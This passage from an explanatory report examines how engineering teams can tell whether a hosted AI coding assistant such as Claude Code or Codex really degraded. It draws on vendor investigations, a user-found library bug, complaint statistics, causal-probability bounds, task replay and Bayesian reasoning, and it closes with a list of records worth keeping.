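InfoQ also takes one Reddit user's experience as confirmation that the length instruction did harm. The user said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic's announced reversal, and that a script countering them produced better output. But the user made no controlled comparison, and the quoted phrase "short and concise" isn't from the instruction that Anthropic published. Other users complained that Claude Code hands tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expect, which Anthropic's account doesn't discuss.

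### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. OpenAI saw no decline in its own use or its main product figures, but it announced an investigation on 24 October, and a team spent the next week working only on it. Tibo reports both the explanations the team accepted and those it rejected, so this is the most informative of the three company reports on method.

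| Suspected cause | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New releases of the Codex program | Ran evaluations on every release from 0.40 on | Equal performance, with about 10% fewer tokens after an improvement in 0.45 |
| Two months of prompt changes | Ran evaluations of the changes | No contribution to a decline |
| Web search | Ran evaluations with it enabled | No contribution to a decline |
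| Software that passes requests to the model | Reviewed over 100 code changes and compared the tokens sent to the model | Two extra line breaks, with no effect |
| Some older hardware | Ran evaluations on each type of hardware | Slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it |
| Bug in how the model's tokens are constrained | Followed up reports of answers that switched language | Under 0.25% of sessions affected |

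The team's evaluations suggested that the older hardware performed worse. The team also trained models to relate hourly user retention to features such as the release, the time of day and the hardware, and these gave some support to the same conclusion. Users don't choose the machine that handles their requests and usually can't tell which one did. Differences between machines therefore can't come from users' expectations and are unlikely to come from harder tasks, unless OpenAI sends particular kinds of work to particular machines.

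The growing number of sessions with summaries, which lower accuracy, is harder to explain. Sessions weren't generally getting longer, since turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady. The extra tools that users were connecting may have triggered some of the summaries, because tool descriptions take up room in the context. Tibo doesn't suggest this or estimate how much each finding contributed to the complaints. OpenAI improved the summaries and now advises users to keep conversations short.

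### The regression a user found

In January 2026, a user traced a fault that remained after OpenAI's investigation. Fitch explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that programs often find shared software libraries through settings on the user's computer. Codex had begun to delete some of those settings at startup as a security measure. Programs that Codex then ran might fail to find the fast libraries for numerical work or graphics chips and use slow ones without warning.

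The first affected release, 0.43.0, came out on 1 October 2025. OpenAI evaluated every release from 0.40 on, including versions from before and after the change, but found no decline, probably because the test machines didn't depend on the deleted settings. A rerun can compare the right versions and still miss a fault if it uses a different kind of computer from the ones affected.

The deletion also happened before the main program began, so the usual diagnostic tools had not yet started and could not record it. Fitch found it by checking the same settings in an ordinary terminal, where they were present, and inside Codex, where they were missing. This comparison needed neither an old version nor a set of graded tasks. A test calculation took about eleven times as long with the fault (2.71 seconds) as without it (0.239 seconds). Fitch puts the slowdown for work on graphics chips at 100 to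 300 times but gives no timings.

Fitch reported the fault on 8 January. OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the first affected release, and thanked Fitch for the investigation in the release notes. The fault can't explain the complaints from September, which came before that release. It slowed programs and didn't make the model's answers worse, though a slow program can fail a test by running out of time. OpenAI's team had noticed sessions in which the model kept retrying tasks with longer time limits. This fault might have caused a few of them, but nobody has shown that it did.

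### Changed use or changed system

All these investigations found something wrong with the system, but they looked much less carefully at whether its use had changed.

| Case | What changed in the system | Published evidence on changed use | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Three serving faults | None | 42 days from first fault to the routing repair |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Reasoning level, deletion bug, length instruction | None | 47 days from first change to last reversal |
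| Codex, autumn 2025 | Hardware, token bug, summaries | More connected tools, steady session lengths | 46 days from the model's launch to the report |
| Codex libraries | Deleted settings | None | 100 days from release to fix |

Anthropic's accounts explain which changes did harm, but they don't show that users' tasks stayed the same. The company's separate analysis of Claude Code sessions found that the work changed a lot over the months that include the spring complaints. The change in work could explain part of what users experienced, but Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown showing how much.

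OpenAI measured use but reports only that set-ups were becoming more complex, not by how much or how many failures this caused. Its conclusion that there was no single large fault is reasonable for the conditions it tested. Fitch's discovery shows that a fault can be severe for a small group yet go undetected in those conditions.

A change in use can also expose more people to an old fault. Suppose a bug halves an assistant's success rate, from 70% to 35%, in sessions that users resume after a long break. If the share of such sessions rises from 5% to 20%, the overall rate falls from about 68% to 63% with no change to the software. Rerunning the current and previous week's versions would show no difference because both contain the bug, but including a version from before the bug would reveal it.

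Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had been using different set-ups from their customers. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its internal use to the public set-up and removed more than 60 of the switches that turn features on for some users. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build.

### What user reports are worth

In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed the decline before the company's evaluations did. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Companies have more reason to publish a long account when they have found a fault, so we can't infer from these cases how often a wave of complaints turns out to be right.

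A complaint is strong evidence of a fault if users would rarely make it about a healthy system. Healthy systems almost never put Thai characters in an English answer, so a few examples were enough to justify looking for a fault. Codex users reported answers that switched to another language in mid-sentence, which led OpenAI to its token bug. Complaints that a model feels less intelligent are weaker evidence because people make them whether or not it has changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes one reason, habituation, in which people get used to what once seemed magical, expect more and notice more flaws.

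The timing of complaints has the same weakness when they coincide with a new release, because the system and users' expectations change together. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, notes that complaints about Claude Opus 5 began within a week of its release in July 2026. In April, the month of Opus 4.7, Claude Code users filed 35 reports of unwarranted refusals, more than in any previous month. That count would also rise if more people were using Claude Code. Maier also argues that a seller can lower the quality of a hosted model through a control buyers can't see. Claude Code's reasoning level was such a control, except that Anthropic announced the change and users could reverse it.

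Even a large number of user impressions may add little evidence of decline, as a poll about Google's Gemini shows. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports more than 1,200 votes from Android Authority readers on whether Gemini had got worse in recent months. Over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% didn't use it. A random sample of that size would have a sampling error under 3 points, but these voters chose to answer a question about decline on a site that had already run an open thread about Gemini getting "dumber". The four answers add up to about 100%, so anyone who thought Gemini had improved could only vote no.

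The poll has no baseline. If the site had asked the same question a year earlier, or about ChatGPT and Claude in the same week, a much higher figure for Gemini now would be some evidence of a specific problem. Without that comparison, the poll shows only that many readers are dissatisfied. One of them compared Gemini unfavourably with Claude Code, but a product can seem worse because its rivals have improved. Another estimated that answers had become about five times less comprehensive, a claim that could be checked with a few saved answers to the same questions.

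OpenAI's improved feedback command lets engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced the answers, which could make even vague complaints useful. Suppose one type of machine handles 10% of the coding assistant's requests but accounts for 20 of 100 complaints. If all machines were equally good and the complaints were independent, the chance of at least 20 coming from that type would be about 0.2%. Habituation can't explain the excess, because it affects users of every machine alike.

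### Status notices from autumn 2026

Providers also announce problems on their status pages, where "degraded performance" often refers to problems unrelated to answer quality. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice from 27 November, describes a rise in requests that returned errors. Anthropic deployed a fix within minutes of identifying the cause.

Two notices about OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol are more ambiguous. Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026) records an incident on 13 October that affected Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode, and the first updates gave no cause. On 27 October, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three parts of the API, and the company was still investigating eight minutes later. It is unclear how that incident ended, or whether the answers got worse, came more slowly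 or failed to arrive. Neither incident seems to have led to a public investigation like the one into Codex in 2025.

Failed requests can lower a team's measured success rate even when the answers that arrive are as good as ever. If the coding assistant still solved 70% of the tasks it could attempt, but 23 of the week's 200 requests returned errors that the team counted as failures, the measured rate would be 62%. The team can rule this out by counting errors separately from wrong answers.

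## What can be concluded about a single past drop

Suppose the coding assistant falls from 70% to 62% for one week and is back at 70% the next. If it had stayed at 62%, the team would have gotten another 200 tasks every week, and comparing the three weeks before the decline with the first three weeks after it began would have given a better than 80% chance of detecting the change. Because the drop ended, the team has only that week's 200 tasks to measure it. It can add earlier weeks to the baseline, but even if it knew the old rate exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would still run from 1 to 15 points.

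Rerunning that week's tasks would help, but the provider may have withdrawn the old snapshot, and the users' projects will have changed. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to reproduce the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, even though it was still in the product.

Someone who asks what caused the drop may want to know whether the system changed, how much of the drop the change caused, or whether the change caused a particular failure, such as a customer's broken payment page. A team can have a firm answer to one of these questions and almost no answer to the others.

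### Whether the system changed, and how much that cost

An operator with a complete list of releases can often tell without statistics that the system changed. Customers of a hosted model have no such list, and a short fault is hard to see in results alone. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares two identical runs of 14 models on 294 questions each, and 221 of the 4,116 results flipped between the runs. The paper acknowledges that if the service had been degraded during one run, the effect would have looked like ordinary noise. More losses than gains would be a clue, but a brief fault adds few losses.

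Finding a change doesn't show that it caused the drop, because a team that releases something every week will always find one. In the earlier paired rerun of 400 stored tasks, the current version did 4 points worse than the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.7 points. The change could therefore explain almost none of an 8-point drop or almost all of it. Logs alone may not identify the cause either, because lower ability and higher difficulty can produce the same results, and some of the week's tasks may have no counterpart in other weeks.

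### Whether the change caused one particular failure

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced a measure for this kind of question, the *probability of necessity*. For the coding assistant, it is

PN = P(the old system would have succeeded | the current system failed)

No log can show this directly, because each task went to only one of the two systems. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what the failure rates alone reveal. If F₁ is the old failure rate and F₂ the current one, and both systems received comparable tasks, then

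max(0, F₂ − F₁) / F₂ ≤ PN ≤ min(F₂, 1 − F₁) / F₂

This calculation assumes that the whole drop was degradation, which raised the failure rate from 30% to 38%. The lower bound is 0.08 / 0.38, or 21%, and the upper bound is 0.38 / 0.38, or 100%.

The range is so wide because the same two failure rates can come from very different numbers of broken tasks. The current system failed 76 of the week's 200 tasks, and the old one would have failed about 60. If the change repaired nothing, it broke about 16 tasks, and the rest would have failed anyway. But the change could also have broken all 76 and repaired about 60 others that the old system would have failed. Tian and Pearl prove that the range can't be narrowed without more assumptions or other kinds of data, so more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help.

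If the change never helped on any task, the answer is exactly 21%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and it is doubtful for AI models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of open-weight models. Each old version had solved 43 to 125 of a set of short programming problems, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those. Harmful changes also repair some tasks, as 4-bit compression did in Kübler and colleagues' tests.

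The 21% is therefore better read as a minimum. The epidemiologists Greenland and Robins likewise point out that the excess cases of a disease among exposed people can be a small part of the cases the exposure caused.

The bounds also matter in court, where a claimant may have to show that something more likely than not caused the harm. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the exposed group's risk to be more than twice the other group's, which guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%. To meet that standard, the assistant's failure rate would have to rise from 30% to more than 60%. But *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that a ratio below two doesn't show that the probability is under 50%. Since the failure rate rose only to 38%, neither the customer nor the company can use the rates to prove whether the update broke the payment page.

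### Narrowing the range with more information about each task

In *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012), extra measurements on each case give narrower bounds. Difficulty labels can do this for the coding assistant. Suppose it got worse on hard tasks only, as in one of the original histories of the drop:

| | Failures expected from the old system | Failures of the current system | Failures the change caused |
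|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 30 of 150 | 30 of 150 | 0 to 30 |
| Hard tasks | 30 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 16 to 20 |
| All | 60 of 200 | 76 of 200 | 16 to 50 |

The old system would have solved only about 20 of the hard tasks, so the change can't have caused more than about 20 of the failures on them. The chance that the change caused a given failure on a hard task is therefore 35 to 43%. For a failure on an easy task, the range is still 0 to 100%, because the change may have made some easy tasks fail and the same number of others succeed.

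Knowing the steps by which a change has its effect can help even more, and *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) studies bounds that use those steps. If an update changed only the search tool's results, and the assistant never searched while building the payment page, the update didn't break the page.

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much a second kind of data can add. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the excess is an eighth of the deaths with the drug. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, about 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it, and the deaths among non-users account for all 28. Both users who died would therefore have survived without the drug. The numbers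 are contrived, but a team with both a random split test and logs from users who picked their own version could reason in the same way.

### Replaying the failed tasks on the old system

If the old system still runs, the team can give it the 76 failed tasks. If it solved 28 of them, or 37%, the 95% confidence interval would be 26 to 48%, much narrower than 21 to 100%.

Part of that 37% is luck, because an unchanged system also solves some of its failed tasks on a second attempt. One coding agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 63.5% of its tasks on a single attempt and 76.2% on at least one of five, so it would have solved about a third of the tasks it failed at first if given four more attempts. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026), a web agent solved 54% of 187 shopping tasks at least once in three runs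 but only 42% in all three. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports a business task on which the same agent scored from 0 to 0.679, although every run began from the same state.

The team should therefore replay the 76 tasks on the current system too. If the current system solves 12 of them, replaying on the old system would have made the change look responsible for about 16% of the failures even if nothing had changed. The difference between the two replays, 16 tasks, is a better estimate of the change's effect, and it is again 21% of the failures.

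The right figure to give the customer depends on what "would have succeeded" means for a system that acts partly at random. The 37% is the chance that the old system would have succeeded with new random numbers. Determining whether it would have succeeded with the same random numbers requires having the originals. Tian and Pearl treat chance as ignorance of fixed conditions and warn that their reasoning needs adjusting when the process itself is random, as in quantum mechanics.

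A language model chooses tokens using computer-generated random numbers, which an operator could save and reuse. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to reconstruct plausible ones afterwards. Choosing a token at random is equivalent to adding a random number to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. One can therefore draw random numbers that would have produced the token the model chose, then apply them to an altered model. This requires the model's scores, which many hosted services hide, and it doesn't account for chance variation in the tools or servers.

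To examine one important failure, the team can run the failed task many times on both systems. If the old system fails the payment page in 6 of 20 runs and the current one in 14 of 20, the probability of necessity for this task is between 57% and 100%. If the old system never fails the task, the probability is 100%. Twenty successes in a row don't quite establish that it never fails, since its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

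### Whether a replay matches the original

Replaying an agent's session means restoring the files, databases and tools it was using. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, repeated the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the original in printed output, database changes and verdict. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most mismatches were in printed login tokens, and the pass-or-fail verdict matched in 70 of the 71 runs with either method. A replay can therefore be good enough to confirm that the recorded actions fail but not to test another model, which might react to the changed text.

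Some differences don't show up in the saved files. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) restored 24 saved states from an environment whose tools failed at random and continued each with a fixed script. The continuation differed from the original in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it too removed every difference. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the error. The final grade never differed, but the script kept retrying failed calls, which a real agent might not do. The paper also sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed (a number that is supposed to fix the random choices), and none of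 the four repeats that could be compared matched.

Recorded results can't replace a live run of the old system. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) switched coding agents to a different model partway through a task. After an early switch, about three-quarters of the runs took a different action at the first step, compared with 6 to 35% of control runs that kept the same model. A method that predicted the outcome from the other model's logs was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success. Five cases are few, but the problem is general because recordings don't contain replies to new tool calls.

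*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns a session many times from a chosen step and compares how often the outcome is bad, to find where the session went wrong. It can also swap in a different model from that step onwards, which gives a team the comparison it needs after an update. Shah has so far validated the method only on artificial examples with a known cause.

### Weighing the causes with Bayes' rule

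When the evidence is incomplete, a team can still estimate how probable each cause is. Using *Bayes' rule*, the team multiplies each cause's *prior*, its probability before seeing the evidence, by the probability that the cause would produce that evidence. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the *posterior*, the cause's updated probability.

Suppose the team has ruled out changed scoring. It thinks that in any given week there is a 10% chance that the assistant degrades, a 20% chance that the tasks get noticeably harder, and a 70% chance that neither happens. For simplicity, suppose also that the two never happen in the same week. A typical degradation produces a measured drop of 8 points or more 50% of the time, harder tasks do so 40% of the time, and chance alone does so about 4% of the time, close to the one-sided p-value of 0.045.

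The team then reruns stored tasks on both versions and finds no significant decline. This result would occur 20% of the time if the model had degraded and 95% of the time if it had not.

| | Prior | Chance of so large a drop | Product | After the drop | After a clean rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation | 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 32% | 9% |
| Harder tasks | 20% | 40% | 8.0% | 51% | 68% |
| Neither | 70% | 4% | 2.8% | 18% | 24% |

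The posteriors add up to 101% because of rounding. The drop triples the probability of degradation, and the clean rerun brings it back to about where it started. The rerun doesn't distinguish harder tasks from bad luck, so harder tasks remain almost three times as likely as bad luck. Running both weeks' tasks on a panel of reference models would help distinguish them.

The result depends heavily on the priors. The next table shows how it changes with the prior for degradation, with the ratio between the priors for the other two causes held fixed.

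| Prior for degradation | After the drop | After a clean rerun | After a rerun that finds a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1% | 40% |
| 10% | 32% | 9% | 88% |
| 50% | 81% | 47% | 99% |

An investigator who thought degradation very unlikely would still doubt it after a rerun that found a decline. One who began at 50%, perhaps because the team had replaced the harness that Monday, would still give it about a 17% chance after a clean rerun. Both would be reasoning correctly from their priors and the evidence. A report can let readers use their own priors by stating the strength of the evidence separately. Here, a clean rerun divides the odds of degradation by 4.75, and a rerun that finds a decline multiplies them by 16.

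The other inputs are partly guesses too. If harder tasks produced a drop this large 10% of the time instead of 40%, the probability of degradation after the drop would rise from 32% to 51%. The team can improve the guess about harder tasks by measuring how much difficulty has varied over past weeks.

Multiplying the evidence from several tests is valid only if the tests can fail for different reasons. Three independent clean reruns would cut the probability of degradation to 0.4%. But if reruns miss one degradation in five because the test machines can't trigger some faults, as probably happened with the deleted settings in Codex, two more clean reruns after the first add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 10%.

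### Records that make a later diagnosis possible

Most of these methods need information that the team must save before anyone notices a drop.

| Record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Dated list of every change to the model, harness, checker and servers | Finding out whether the system changed that week |
| Settings of each request, the model name the service returned and the server's address | Finding misrouted requests and changed defaults |
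| Full request, with its files and the tools' replies | Running the task again |
| Starting state, including databases, clock, login tokens and the position in the random-number sequence | Restoring the conditions of the original run |
| Answer, verdict and any error message | Rescoring old answers and separating errors from wrong answers |
| User and session behind each task | Allowing for tasks that come in clusters |
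| Old version, or its saved answers to the stored tasks | Comparing the versions task by task |
| Weekly results on anchor tasks | Separating a decline from harder tasks |

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logs, covers some of this, with fields for the requested model, the seed and the token limit. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cautions that the provider named in a log may not be the one that ran the model, and suggests comparing the requested model, the returned model and the server's address.

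A team that can't store every task should keep the failures and a random sample of all tasks. With only the failures, the team can investigate what the old system would have done on those tasks, but it can't compare the two versions' success rates.

The records also have to be kept until the investigation ends. Anthropic's routing fault lasted 42 days, so a team that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the earliest records of a similar fault before repairing it. Users' requests may contain private code, which is a reason to delete them early. Version numbers, settings and verdicts reveal much less, so a team can usually keep them longer.
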